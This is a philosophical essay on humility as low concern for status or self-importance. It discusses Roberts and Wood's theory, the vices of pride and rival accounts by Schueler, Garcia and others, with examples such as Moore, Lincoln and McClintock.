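# Humility as Low Concern for Status and Self-Forgetfulness

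## What humility is and what a theory of it has to explain

Humility is a character trait that shows in how people relate to their own merits and failings. Most philosophers who write about it today consider it a virtue, and several religious traditions prize it, but there is no agreement on what it is. Many accounts define it as having a low opinion of oneself, or at least one that is not too high. Other theories define it by what people care about and pay attention to. On these theories, humble people care little about their own rank and importance, or they habitually attend to things other than themselves.

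The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) changed the direction of English-language philosophy, yet Norman Malcolm, a philosopher who knew him, wrote that it seemed never to have occurred to Moore that he was eminent. Malcolm remembered a small class in which Moore mentioned an article he had published some years before and remarked, without embarrassment, that it was a good one. On other occasions Moore called earlier work of his a "dreadful muddle". What makes such a person humble, when he plainly knew the article was good and did not run himself down for show? One answer is that he cared whether his articles were right, but cared very little how either verdict affected his reputation.

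### Humility, modesty and status

The dictionary definition of humility is not much help with Moore. In *The Scope of Humility*, Baehr (2017) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "having a lowly opinion of oneself", and cites the medieval mystic Walter Hilton, who told his readers to think themselves viler than any other creature. Few people who now defend humility as a virtue mean anything like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018) defines it more loosely as a general response to one's own goodness or achievements. That leaves open whether the response is a belief, a desire or a habit of attention, and theories of humility differ on this point.

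Much of the literature is about "modesty". Philosophers set aside the sense in which a house or an income is modest, and usually the sexual sense too. Many then use "modesty" and "humility" interchangeably. Those who separate them disagree about the difference. Some say modesty is public and humility private. Some say humility requires underrating oneself and modesty does not, while others say the reverse. For simplicity, this report calls the trait humility and uses "modesty" only when discussing writers who use that word.

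Low-concern theories of humility need a precise definition of status. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. People give it to those who seem able and willing to help them reach their own goals. Status is therefore rank in a particular group, and the same person can have a lot of it at work and very little at home. It differs from power, which rests on control over resources and punishments and lets a boss get deference from employees who don't want to give it. It also differs from belonging, since a group can like and fully accept someone whom nobody looks up to. So a person may want friends, or the authority to get a job done, and still have little interest in status.

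### Three tests for a theory

Philosophers have mostly judged theories of humility by how well they explain false modesty, why it is odd to call oneself humble, and why humility is good.

Humility cannot be defined by behaviour alone, because false modesty can look the same. A surgeon who waves compliments away may be humble, or may have noticed that waving them away brings more of them. The difference has to lie in the surgeon's state of mind. People also seem to have good reason to fake humility. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, report five preregistered studies with 1,811 participants. In two of them, employed people rated coworkers whom the researchers had picked at random from a list each participant supplied. The more a coworker seemed to want status, the less the participant respected and admired them, though the link was weak (coefficients of −0.12 and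 −0.14). In the experiments, participants gave a colleague less status when a description of that colleague included a strong desire for it. The main reason seems to be that people who want status look selfish. Anyone who wants to be admired therefore does well to hide it, so an observer learns rather little from self-effacing behaviour alone.

The oddness of "I am humble" is harder to describe exactly. People who call themselves humble seem to cast doubt on their humility, which need not happen when they call themselves compassionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people seem less modest even if they only dwell on their modesty without mentioning it, whereas a just person can think of an action as just.

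Hughes (2022), in *Demystifying Humility's Paradoxes*, argues that there is no real paradox in saying "I am humble", because the remark does not refute itself every time someone says it, as "there are no sentences" does. Hughes imagines Laura, a doctoral student looking for a humble adviser. Laura has watched Professor Smith play down his achievements and steer conversation away from himself, and his colleagues and students call him humble. When she asks him outright whether he is humble, he says yes. It would be strange for Laura to treat that answer as evidence against everything else she knows. Hughes adds that theories based on belief and theories based on attention can both explain why the remark is usually odd, and concludes that its oddness should not settle which theory is right.

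That seems correct, but we still have to explain why the remark grates when someone volunteers it and is much less jarring when it answers a sincere question. A theory based on concern for status explains this easily, because volunteering the remark usually looks like a bid for admiration and answering Laura's question does not.

A theory of humility also has to explain why humility is good, if it is. Aristotle's ideal, the great-souled man, deserves great honours and knows it, which leaves little obvious room for humility. David Hume put humility among the "monkish virtues", along with fasting and solitude, and thought that such traits sour the temper. He thought better of modesty when he took it to mean "a due attention and regard for others". Among humility's defenders, Thomas Aquinas held that it opens people to God's grace. Others value it because it reduces jealousy and makes social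 life easier, because it expresses kindness, or because it fits the fact that all people have equal moral standing.

A defender of a low-concern theory can point to the harm that status-seeking does. In the research that Anderson and colleagues review, people who feel disrespected often turn angry and sometimes violent. A study of killings in Detroit found that threats to status were the most common trigger of homicidal conflicts between men. But the same review also links the desire for status to hard work, generosity and self-sacrifice, because these can win respect too. Someone who stopped caring about status and put nothing in its place might do less for other people. So the defender has to explain what humble people care about instead, or why their indifference to status is good even when it doesn't change what they do.

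### Whether only people with merits can be humble

Moore had something to be humble about. Michael Slote called modesty a dependent virtue because it requires some other good thing to be modest about, such as talent or success. Nicolas Bommarito agrees, but he includes goods that merely reflect on a person, like a child's achievements or the local team's victories. Aaron Ben-Ze'ev and Sungwoo Um deny that modesty depends on having such goods. For Ben-Ze'ev, modesty is the knowledge that all people have equal moral worth, and a person with no particular merits can know that as well as anyone.

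If humility is weak concern for status, Ben-Ze'ev's side of this dispute looks stronger. A mediocre philosopher can crave rank as badly as a great one, or be just as free of the craving. But that freedom is hard to distinguish from resignation. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people with almost no chance of high status may come to want it less in order to protect themselves. Someone who stopped wanting admiration because it was never going to come has a weak concern for status, but not obviously a virtue. Cases like Moore's are easier to interpret because resignation cannot explain them.

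### Belief, concern and attention

Most rival theories treat humility as a way of judging oneself. Driver (2001), in *The Virtues of Ignorance*, a chapter of *Uneasy Virtue*, counts modesty among the virtues that involve ignorance, because modest people underestimate their own worth. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) objects that lacking valuable knowledge is no virtue, while lacking trivial knowledge is no intellectual defect. Accuracy theorists don't require ignorance, only that people not overrate themselves or that they judge their standing correctly. A third group, which includes Baehr, holds that humble people are aware of their limitations and own up to them. Baehr assigns the proper view of one's strengths to a separate virtue, proper pride.

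Suppose two violinists are equally talented and each knows exactly how good she is. One reads her reviews before breakfast and cares whose name comes first on the poster. The other forgets that there are reviews. Neither overrates her playing, so a simple accuracy theory gives no reason to call one humbler than the other. On a low-concern theory, only the second is humble. Someone can also underestimate himself without being humble at all, like a chess player who miscounts his wins and so ranks himself too low, but describes each win at length to everyone in the club.

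A defender of the belief theories can answer that the first violinist must have some further false belief, perhaps that her talent makes her matter more than other people. Some vain people surely do believe that. But it also seems possible to sincerely believe that everyone has equal worth and still want the applause. If such people exist, a false belief about worth doesn't explain their lack of humility.

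Robert C. Roberts and W. Jay Wood, who gave the best-known concern-based theory, hold that humility is a weak or absent concern for the kind of importance people seek in being superior, admired or in control. Attention theorists such as Bommarito hold that modest people seldom dwell on their merits, however well they know them. Beliefs can still play a role in both views. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who define modesty as not caring how one ranks, note that people who do not care about their rank will often not know it, because they never check. Theorists disagree about which of these features is basic and which follow from it.

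### How much people want status

Describing someone's concern for status as unusually weak assumes that there is a usual strength. Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, economics, sociology and other fields to find out whether the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. They set four conditions for a motive to count as fundamental. Satisfying the motive must affect long-term well-being and health, and the motive must drive a wide range of behaviour. It must not be a by-product of another motive, and it must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

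They conclude that the desire for status meets all four. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status reported greater well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of .45. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted well-being in every region. Seven in ten of 1,500 office workers said they would give up a raise for a grander job title. An analysis of 208 stress experiments found that cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more than three times as much when others might judge the participant badly as when nobody would.

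Some psychologists, including Mark Leary, doubt that the desire for status is fundamental and suspect that people want status as a route to acceptance. But in every reviewed study that controlled for acceptance, status still predicted well-being, self-esteem or health. People also avoid asking for help when it would make them look less competent, even though asking can make others like them more. This is reasonable evidence that status and belonging are separate goals. It is less clear how much the well-being results reveal about the desire for status, since they concern having it rather than wanting it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) separated the two and found that psychological health was associated with seeing one's status as high, but not with aspiring to high status. If this finding holds up, people who care little about status would not be psychologically healthier just for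 caring more.

The evidence across cultures was thin in 2015 and has improved since. Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, asked 15,915 people about seven basic motives, including how much it matters to them that others respect their rank. The status motive appeared everywhere but was seldom the strongest. In the first wave, status scored an average of 3.91 in Chile and 5.08 in China, while caring for family scored 5.57 and 5.90 respectively. In *Family Matters*, which has data from 27 societies, people also generally put family motives first. Both studies rely on self-reports, and people tend to hide a wish for status, so the true status scores may be somewhat higher, but a status drive can still be widespread without being the strongest motive in most people's lives.

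Some evidence suggests that people want to rank above others, not only to have high status. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) gave 226 students false reports of how their group had rated them and the other members. Students told they were rated high felt better when the others were rated low than when the others were also rated high, although the difference was only borderline significant (p = .051). When everyone was rated equally, students felt no better with high ratings than with low ones. In a companion survey of 715 people, participants preferred outranking others even if it meant lower status for everyone, themselves included. Both samples were limited, one to students and the other to online workers, but the result matters for Roberts and Wood, who count superiority over others among the things that proud people seek.

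People differ in how strongly they want status, and researchers know little about those who hardly want it. In one laboratory study, 88 per cent of participants wanted the first or second rank in their group. Follow-up work found that people chose a lower rank when they thought the group expected it of them. They were deferring to other people's opinion of their place, which is quite unlike Moore's lack of interest in status.

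## Roberts and Wood: humility as the absence of concern for self-importance

Robert C. Roberts and W. Jay Wood are American philosophers who write about the virtues. They first published their theory of humility in a 2003 essay, "Humility and Epistemic Goods", and expanded it for chapter 9 of their book *Intellectual Virtues* (2007), which is about the character traits that help people gain knowledge. In this early version, humble people care unusually little about status. Roberts and Wood later changed the theory so that perfectly humble people have no concern for something narrower, which they call self-importance.

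### Low concern for status

Roberts and Wood approach humility through its opposites. Church and Barrett's *Intellectual Humility* reproduces Roberts and Wood's original list of thirteen vices, which includes arrogance, vanity, snobbishness, domination and selfish ambition. In this early version, vanity is an excessive concern for other people's good opinion, and arrogance is a habit of inferring from one's superiority that one has rights one does not have. Humble people care too little about their standing to be very vain or arrogant. Roberts and Wood's 2007 book calls humility "a striking or unusual unconcern for social importance".

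Intellectual humility is the same trait in a person's intellectual life. The 2003 essay defines it as "an unusually low dispositional concern" for the status people get when their intellectual community considers them talented, accomplished and skilled. "Dispositional" means that the lack of concern has to last, so a scholar who doesn't mind a hostile review only because she is tired does not qualify. The definition applies especially to people who care so much about knowledge for its own sake that status hardly interests them. The word "especially" leaves room for other explanations of the low concern, but Roberts and Wood have love of knowledge in mind.

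Moore is one of their examples too. In *What Is It to Be Intellectually Humble?* (2012), written for the website Big Questions Online, Roberts cites Alice Ambrose, who heard Moore lecture on truth at Cambridge. She reported that he criticised claims from his own earlier lectures as if an anonymous philosopher had made them. Sometimes he announced that he was skipping to a later stage of an argument because he did not know how to get there. Roberts thinks Moore did this because he cared so much about getting truth right that he had little concern left for protecting his position as an important professor.

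Such a person might learn more. A vain philosopher will be slow to give up a published claim, and an arrogant scientist may offend the people who control access to the equipment. In *How Might Intellectual Humility Lead to Scientific Insight?*, an essay for the same website, Wood adds that humble people tend to judge themselves accurately because they have no conceit to distort their view. On this view, the accuracy theorists have mistaken an effect of humility for humility itself. Wood also admits knowing of no research showing that humble scientists discover more than proud ones.

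Roberts and Wood later acknowledged a weakness in the early version. People can care a great deal about status without being vain. A candidate needs voters to think well of her, and a man looking for work needs a good reputation to support his family. If humility is low concern for status, both seem less humble just because they have a practical use for a good reputation.

Roberts had begun to address this problem in *The Vice of Pride* (2009), where he writes that when people call a proud person's concern with himself "inordinate", they usually mean it is the wrong kind of concern, not simply too much. Someone could in principle be extremely concerned about his standing and still be humble, if he valued it only as a means to some good end. The apostle Paul, for example, may have needed the early churches to recognise him as an apostle to do an apostle's work. But Roberts suspects that people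 who give this excuse usually just want others to honour them.

### Self-importance and importance as a person

If the strength of a person's interest in status does not settle whether they are humble, a theory has to specify what proud people want status for. Roberts and Wood (2019), in *Understanding, Humility, and the Vices of Pride*, a chapter of Heather Battaly's *Routledge Handbook of Virtue Epistemology*, answer that they want self-importance. Roberts and Wood use the term to mean the special worth that conceited people think they have, rather than conceit itself, as in everyday English. Proud people seek this worth in different ways. Envious people wish they had it and resent others for having it, vain people feel they have it while others are applauding them, and bullies expect to get it by pushing people around.

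Roberts and Wood use the term "vehicles of self-importance" for the things through which people try to matter more, mainly achievement, admiration, privilege and control. A bully, for example, wants control over others because he thinks it makes him matter more. The vehicles are not bad in themselves. An orchestra conductor needs control over eighty players, and can want it for the sake of the music.

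Roberts and Wood contrast self-importance with importance as a person, which is real and may rightly matter to people. In *Humility and the Vices of Pride* (2017), Roberts gives examples of people who treat themselves as important in this good sense. One puts moral duty before applause, another rejoices in the love of friends, and another keeps their self-respect when others despise them. Roberts also thinks that everyone needs love and respect, and that people who never get them can come to hate themselves. So a humble person can want respect and be hurt when it doesn't come.

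The psychological research on status is hard to apply to the theory because Anderson and colleagues count both respect and admiration as status. Roberts considers the need for respect healthy and the pursuit of admiration for its own sake a poor substitute for it. A questionnaire that asks people how much they want others to respect their rank will get high scores from the vain, but also from people who want only the ordinary respect that Roberts thinks everyone needs.

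Roberts and Wood consider self-importance a false value, because nobody's worth as a person rises when a rival fails. Roberts illustrates this in *Self-Perception and Humility* (2017) with a story about two sisters, Hendrika and Silvia, who once performed together. Silvia becomes world-famous while Hendrika gives music lessons in their home town. Hendrika accuses her sister of a terrible crime on very weak evidence and refuses to back down even after losing in court. Roberts traces the accusation to envy, which makes Hendrika see Silvia's success as lowering her own worth. Silvia's fame may well have taken some bookings from Hendrika, but her worth as a person did not depend on it.

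Some people, such as Aristotle's great-souled man, would not accept that this kind of worth is false. Roberts and Wood can call his concern for honour a mistake only if they assume that people do not differ in basic worth, however much they differ in merit. Many people accept that premise, but it is a moral claim that the psychology of pride does not prove. Roberts acknowledges that people's views of humility often depend on their moral and religious outlooks, and says that his own comes from the New Testament read with the help of Greek philosophy.

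### The vices of pride

Roberts and Wood use the distinction between self-importance and its vehicles to sort the vices of pride into five classes, according to where the proud person looks for importance. They give most of these vices a guiding thought, an idea of what makes the proud person important.

| Class | Vice | What seems to make me important |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted agency | Selfish ambition | Achieving more than others, so that they admire and envy me |
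| | Domination | Making other people's actions and feelings extensions of my own will |
| | Hyper-autonomy | Depending on as few people as possible |
| Empty self-display | Vanity | Other people's admiration, applause and envy |
| | Pretentiousness | Putting myself on show to win that admiration |
| Corrupt entitlement | Arrogance | Having special privileges |
| Invidious comparison | Snobbery | Belonging to an elite |
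| | Self-righteousness | Being morally better than somebody |
| | Invidious pride | Other people mattering less than I do |
| | Envy | The same superiority, which I lack because others matter more |
| Tribal superiority | Racism, sexism and the like | Belonging to the group that sets the standard for being human |

Roberts and Wood do not state a guiding thought for tribal superiority, so the wording in the table follows their description of it. Roberts's essay for general readers leaves out that class and has only four.

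Each class misuses something ordinary. People nearly always act with or through others, and domination and hyper-autonomy are two ways of refusing to share the credit. A dominating person treats other people's actions as his own, while a hyper-autonomous person denies that anyone helped. In *Learning Intellectual Humility*, Roberts (2016) imagines a man whose friend works tirelessly to save him from financial ruin. The man secretly resents her afterwards because thinking of her reminds him that he needed help.

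Domination can be gentle. Roberts and Wood's example is Ivan Ilyich, the magistrate in Tolstoy's story, who never abuses his power and even tries to soften it. He enjoys knowing that he could crush anyone who comes before him and chooses to be nice instead. When a Quaker friend told Benjamin Franklin that people found him overbearing in argument, Franklin gave up words like "certainly" and began saying "I conceive" or "I imagine". People then gave way to him more often. Franklin admitted that he had gained more of the appearance of humility than the reality, and Roberts suspects that he still wanted to dominate people, only more genteelly. A low-concern theorist can therefore explain Franklin's false modesty without assuming that he thought too highly of himself.

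Roberts and Wood call vain and pretentious self-display empty because its only purpose is to exalt oneself, and because admiration does not satisfy the need for love and respect behind it. An arrogant person usually claims privileges he doesn't have, like a film star who expects the police to overlook his driving. But someone can also be arrogant about a privilege he does have. A government employee may need her high security clearance for her work and still enjoy it mainly because her colleagues have to wait outside.

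A harder case is a person who thinks she is better than other people and may be right. Aunt Emily, in Walker Percy's novel *The Moviegoer*, tells her irresponsible nephew that people of her class are better than others because they meet their obligations and don't whine. Roberts argues that she could still be humble. She is glad not to be like her nephew, but she isn't glad that he is not like her, and she would be pleased if everyone came up to her standard. Someone with invidious pride would be disappointed to have nobody to look down on.

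This suggests that we can detect concern for self-importance by asking whether a person would still be satisfied if everyone else did equally well. Anderson and Hildreth came close to running that test on their students, whose pleasure in a high rating disappeared when everyone else got the same one. By Roberts's standard that is a bad sign, although it shows only how the students felt after a single rating, not what they wanted in general.

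Snobbery and tribal superiority both involve groups, but they involve different views of outsiders. A snobbish Princeton graduate may think people from the state university are less special than Princetonians, but doesn't doubt that they are fully human. Roberts and Wood think racists and sexists regard their own group as the normal kind of person and everyone else as falling short.

Roberts and Wood deny that these guiding thoughts make their theory one more theory about having the right opinion of oneself, even though the thoughts sound like beliefs. They say that a bully may sincerely agree that other people are not just tools for his use and still see them as tools when he is shouting at them. The thought that they are tools is part of how the situation looks to him, and it looks that way because of what he wants. Similarly, the violinist who reads her reviews before breakfast may believe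 that everyone has equal worth but still feel smaller when a rival gets top billing. On Roberts and Wood's account, she lacks humility because of that feeling and the concern behind it, whatever she would say about human worth.

Roberts also describes the opposite case, a figure skater who judges herself very accurately because she wants to win. She listens to her coach, holds back her excuses and becomes one of the best in the world. She also bosses weaker skaters around and enjoys their falls. Her accuracy serves her pride, so accuracy and humility cannot be the same thing. Roberts does allow that humility requires one kind of accurate self-perception, seeing that one's worth does not depend on beating anyone, because envy and the other vices of pride prevent people from seeing this.

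### From low concern to none

If self-importance is a false value, no amount of concern for it is healthy, so in the later theory perfect humility is the complete absence of that concern. Roberts writes that "humility is the absence of the vices of pride". Roberts's 2025 book *Attention to Virtues* devotes a whole part to humility, titled "A Virtue of Indifference".

Roberts and Wood doubt that any mere human being has ever been perfectly humble. People naturally tend to rank themselves, and schools and workplaces constantly grade them. Roberts and Wood therefore keep a more lenient standard for real people, and Roberts calls someone remarkably humble if they are "well below average" in these concerns. The absence account describes the ideal, but something very like the old low-concern account still applies to actual people.

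By the lenient standard, a moderately vain person in a sufficiently vain profession would count as humble, because she would be well below average in vanity. It seems wrong to call her humble just because her colleagues are worse. The absolute ideal helps here, since how far she is from having no vanity doesn't depend on her colleagues. It is perhaps most accurate to say that she is humbler than they are but still not very humble.

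People can also be humble in some ways and not in others. Roberts describes humility as a family of lacks, each the absence of a vice, and thinks it barely possible for someone to accept help gladly and still be vain. He thinks it likely that the vices go together in most people, but he doesn't present this as a research finding.

Some philosophers think that even an unusually low concern for self-importance may be too high for humility. Peterson (2017), in *Humility in the Deficient*, supports Roberts and Wood but objects that writers on humility nearly always choose high achievers as examples. Her example is an alcoholic she calls Gary, who told his story in a book published by Alcoholics Anonymous. Gary had become the kind of person he once crossed the street to avoid. He went to meetings for two years and disliked the people there, but then he began to listen to them. Eventually he spent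 a day going from office to office to apologise to people he had wronged, one of whom called the police.

Peterson argues that humble people have given up the aversion to being inferior as well as the desire to be superior. A champion can easily be relaxed about rank because nobody will look down on her, but Gary had to let other people see that he was near the bottom. His case supports Roberts and Wood against those who reserve humility for the talented, and it also makes their standard more demanding. It doesn't settle whether Gary had stopped minding his low place or had only learned to put up with it.

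### Selfish and virtuous ambition

Ambition is a good test of the later theory because ambitious people care about what they achieve and often about who knows it. Roberts and Wood define ambition as a steady purpose to accomplish something well. It is virtuous when the thing is truly good and the person wants it for its own sake. Someone who succeeds in such an ambition gains real importance as a person and may be quietly aware of it. The ambition becomes selfish to the extent that she sees the achievement as raising her above other people.

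The same activity can therefore be virtuous in one person and vicious in another. A philosopher who spends years studying humility has a virtuous ambition if her final aim is to understand it. Her ambition is selfish if she ultimately wants to become famous because fame will make her superior, even if she would also like to understand humility. Some tasks, though, can be done purely for an external reward without fault, as when a printer makes labels for canned food only to earn money.

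Roberts and Wood think it is fine for ambitious people to want to do a good thing themselves, not just to see it done. In Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, Sydney Carton wants to be the one who takes Charles Darnay's place at the guillotine, because after a wasted life he wants to amount to something. Roberts and Wood think this is a proper concern for his importance as a person. They also accept pride in a finished piece of work, provided that the pleasure is in the work and not in having beaten somebody.

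Their main example is Abraham Lincoln, who ran for office at 23 and told the voters that his greatest ambition was to be "truly esteemed of my fellow men, by rendering myself worthy of their esteem". This sounds like a wish for status, which would count against his humility on the 2003 definition. On the later theory, Lincoln was aiming at real importance as a person if he mainly wanted to deserve the esteem, but at self-importance if he wanted it because it would raise him above other men.

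Roberts and Wood say we cannot tell which it was from the sentence alone, only by looking back from Lincoln's later life. As president, he put up with years of abuse while he worked to save the Union. General George McClellan treated him with open insolence, and Lincoln apparently never took revenge. Roberts and Wood think he was confident enough of his dignity that he did not need to insist even on the deference a general owes a president. They do not attribute his restraint to a low opinion of himself. He also overruled his cabinet when he thought he had to, so his humility did not make him a weak leader.

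They also make allowances for age. Young people often want to do something great before they know what it will be, so their ambition is bound to be partly about themselves. Roberts and Wood expect this self-concern to fade as a person becomes absorbed in particular work. That seems reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to apply to the young, because an ambitious 23-year-old who will one day forget himself in his work may look and even feel the same as one who never will.

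Harry Truman liked to point out that people get more done if they don't mind who gets the credit, and he insisted on naming the plan to rebuild Europe after his secretary of state, George Marshall, rather than himself. Roberts and Wood see this as ambition without the hunger for credit. The example is weaker evidence than the Lincoln case, because Truman faced a Republican Congress, where a plan with his name on it might have done worse. A vain but shrewd president could have made the same choice. Still, a president who badly needed the credit would have found it harder to give up, even when giving it up was clever.

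### How an absence can be a virtue

Many philosophers will object that a virtue cannot be a mere absence. A just person's desire for justice explains what they do. Humble people thank those who helped them and share the credit, but if humility is only the lack of certain desires, it can't explain these actions, because a missing desire doesn't move anyone to act.

Roberts accepts that humility supplies no motive. He had long divided the virtues into two main groups. Some, like justice and compassion, consist mainly in caring about something. Others, like courage and self-control, are more like abilities that people can use for many different ends. Roberts puts humility in neither group, since it is not a concern for lowliness or for being humble, and it is not a skill.

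Roberts replies that a single action usually shows more than one virtue. When a scientist thanks her assistants by name, gratitude and fairness move her to do it. Her humility is the absence of a concern that would get in the way. If she were hyper-autonomous, she would want the discovery to be all her own work and would find it hard to thank anyone else. Roberts and Wood's example of such a person is Josiah Bounderby, the factory owner in Dickens's *Hard Times*, who boasts that he has nobody but himself to thank for his success. Roberts gives the same answer to people who say that acting humbly takes skill. Thanking people well does take skill, but the skill need not come from humility.

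Roberts and Wood accept that some instances of humility consist entirely in not reacting as most people would. For example, a surgeon might hear that her closest friend has become head of surgery at the best hospital in town and feel no envy. Her lack of envy shows humility because most people in her position would have felt it.

The reply explains humble actions well. It also fits Gary's apologies, since he made them because he was terrified of drinking again, and pride no longer stopped him. But it also shows that "the absence of the vices of pride" cannot be the whole definition, since a stone lacks those vices too. Roberts and Wood agree that the absence counts as humility only in the right kind of subject, normally a person with virtues such as justice, generosity and compassion. Roberts adds that the person's life must have some aim beyond the self, and denies, for example, that someone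 who lost the vices through a brain injury would be humble.

It also matters which comes first, the love of something else or the lack of pride. In the early version, people lose interest in status because they love knowledge. In the reply to the objection, the lack of pride removes an obstacle to other virtues. Both can be true of the same person, and Roberts says that humility and a person's other concerns support each other. The love seems to come first in his example of John the Baptist, who had crowds and disciples of his own until Jesus drew them away. John said that his joy was complete. Roberts finds no sign that he was denying himself anything, and thinks he was so pleased about the coming kingdom of God that his own fading importance was not an issue for him.

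### Barbara McClintock's Nobel Prize

Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for her work in genetics. As Roberts tells it, she found the fame mostly a nuisance because it interrupted her research. She was glad that other scientists recognised and used her work, but she did not think the recognition made her important.

If humility supplies no motive, McClintock went back to work because she loved genetics, not because she was humble. But her humility can still explain things about her that her love of genetics does not. A second geneticist might love the subject exactly as much and also love being famous. He would go back to the laboratory too, but only after the interviews, and he would check who had cited him before he looked at his results. The two differ only in that he wants fame and she doesn't. Roberts calls that difference humility, and it explains why they behave differently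 even though it moves neither of them to do research.

Roberts would add that love of the subject can also cause the difference. Attention is limited, so a person may lose interest in fame because research takes all of theirs. But the second geneticist is still possible, since many people love both their work and being praised for it. Love of knowledge therefore makes humility more likely but doesn't guarantee it, which is a good reason to treat them as separate virtues, as Roberts does.

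McClintock's annoyance is not conclusive evidence of humility. Shy people also dislike fame, and so do arrogant people who think no committee is fit to judge them. Roberts's interpretation depends on why she was annoyed, which he can only infer from how she spoke and behaved. The theory does at least distinguish between the possible reasons. She fits the account if she resented the ceremony because it kept her from her research, but not if she thought it beneath her.

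### The humble white supremacist

McClintock loved something good, but Roberts also imagines a white supremacist who is devoted to the purity of "Nordic blood" and wants nothing for himself. He takes a minor role in the organisation and does small jobs that nobody thanks him for. He feels no envy when other members win praise for less impressive contributions than his. Roberts says that this man's project is despicable and that he is not virtuous overall, but concludes that he has the virtue of humility.

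This follows from the reply to the motivation objection. If humility only removes an obstacle, it makes a person better at pursuing whatever he already cares about. A racist movement, for example, runs more smoothly when its members don't quarrel over titles. Courage can also serve bad ends, since a brave bank robber is more dangerous than a timid one, but many philosophers still call it a virtue. Roberts can call humility a virtue too, but then he cannot say that it makes everyone who has it better overall, or that the world is better whenever someone has it.

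But the example fits badly with the later list of vices, because Roberts and Wood now count racism as a vice of pride, in the class of tribal superiority. A man who thinks his race is the standard for humanity would seem to have that vice in an extreme form, however little he cares about his place in the organisation. Roberts tries to block this by stipulating that the man takes no pride in belonging to the race and simply wants its superiority preserved. Someone who was not "Nordic" himself might hold such a view, much as a person can want to protect a breed of horse, but it is hard to believe of a man who has given his life to a movement for people like himself. In any realistic version of the case, he no longer wants to be superior as an individual but still wants to be superior as a member of a group.

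Roberts and Wood could therefore say that most real supremacists are humble in one respect and very proud in another. That is more plausible than calling such a man humble without qualification, and it fits Roberts's view that humility can be partial. The purely disinterested supremacist, if there could be one, would still count as humble. Roberts and Wood can say one thing in favour of his humility: he does not make the mistake of thinking that his worth depends on rising above other people, though he is catastrophically wrong about nearly everything else that matters.

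## Is indifference to rank enough for humility?

Roberts counts his disinterested supremacist as humble because of what the man does not want. Other philosophers have also defined humility or modesty by what a person does not care about. Their critics have responded with examples of people who lack the relevant concern but still don't seem humble, such as a man who ignores other people's opinions because he despises them, a professor who cares nothing for status but can't admit a mistake, and a wife who doesn't mind coming last because she thinks her own wishes hardly matter.

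### Admiration, rank and being impressed with oneself

G. F. Schueler argued in 1997 that modest people know they have real accomplishments but do not care whether others think highly of them for those accomplishments. This is narrower than indifference to other people's opinions in general. A novelist who is modest in this sense may be upset if her neighbours think her unkind, but she doesn't care whether they admire her for her novels.

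Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with Schueler's, is about rank rather than admiration. The two definitions usually apply to the same people, but not always. Suppose the novelist badly wants her new book to impress her father but never wonders whether it is better than anyone else's. She is modest by Arpaly and Schroeder's definition but not by Schueler's. Her sister might keep her own manuscripts in a drawer and want no admirers, yet lie awake wondering whether she or the novelist writes better. The sister is not modest by Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, though at first sight she is by Schueler's.

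J. L. A. Garcia defined humility in 2006 as being unimpressed with oneself. In *Intellectual Humility as Attitude*, Tanesini takes this to mean that humble people don't delight in their good qualities, dwell on them or want to draw attention to them. Garcia's condition is about how people react to themselves, so they could fail it even with no rival or admirer around. Tanesini objects that a scientist can feel elated at an important discovery without being vain. But Garcia does allow humble people to be pleased with what they have done. They don't make too much of it when they think about themselves, because their flaws and limitations are more prominent to them.

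These definitions leave out why a person might want admiration or rank. Julia Driver objected to Schueler's account with the example of a political leader who wants people to admire her because her good cause depends on it. Roberts and Wood addressed the same difficulty by asking what a person wants status for, but Schueler can't do that if modest people do not care about admiration at all.

Schueler has also changed his explanation of why this indifference is good. In 1997 he argued that people who want credit for their accomplishments want something they don't deserve, because the accomplishments ultimately come from causes outside their control. Maes, in *Modesty, Asymmetry, and Hypocrisy*, replies that by this reasoning an audience would be wrong to give a brilliant lecturer an ovation, which nobody believes. Woodcock (1999), reviewing a later exchange between Schueler and Driver, reports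 that Schueler now values modesty because it reveals a person whose goals come from herself and not from others. Woodcock thinks this describes autonomy or strength of character, and that someone utterly indifferent to what others thought of her would seem more sociopathic than virtuous.

The charge of sociopathy is too strong if a person is indifferent only to admiration for their accomplishments. Moore seems to have come close to this indifference and was nothing like a sociopath. But Woodcock is right about autonomy, because very arrogant people can have goals that are entirely their own.

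### The aloof superior

Maes imagines a philosopher who announces that he does not care what anyone thinks of him, because he knows that he is brilliant and one of the most important authors alive. He isn't seeking compliments and would probably be irritated to get one, but he is still extremely immodest.

Aristotle's great-souled man is a more dignified version of the same character. He has every virtue and ranks honour above all other external goods, but as Peterson notes, he does not consider even honour worth very much. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he takes moderate pleasure in great honours from good people and despises honours from just anyone. He gives help readily but is ashamed to receive it, because Aristotle thinks giving is the mark of a superior and receiving the mark of an inferior. If humility were indifference to most people's opinions, he would be humble, yet his shame at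 accepting help suggests that he strongly dislikes being beneath anybody.

Driver argued against Schueler that a person can be indifferent to others' opinions and still be full of herself. Woodcock reports that Schueler replied by distinguishing two kinds of indifference. Modest people do not care at all whether others are impressed. An aloof person may stop caring only because he has decided that the people around him are not worth respecting, and he would still want to impress people he considers his equals. This reply works well for the great-souled man, who still enjoys honours from the right people.

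Maes's philosopher is harder to exclude, since he may not care about anybody's opinion of him except his own. Schueler considered such a person in 1997, writing that even a complete misanthrope lacks modesty if she still cares whether she thinks highly of herself for her accomplishments. This excludes the philosopher, and probably also the novelist's sister, but it means modesty is no longer just a matter of how people relate to an audience. Garcia thinks Schueler still misidentifies what is wrong with vain people. On Garcia's view, their fault is that they exalt themselves, and they would be no better if they did so without caring whether they did.

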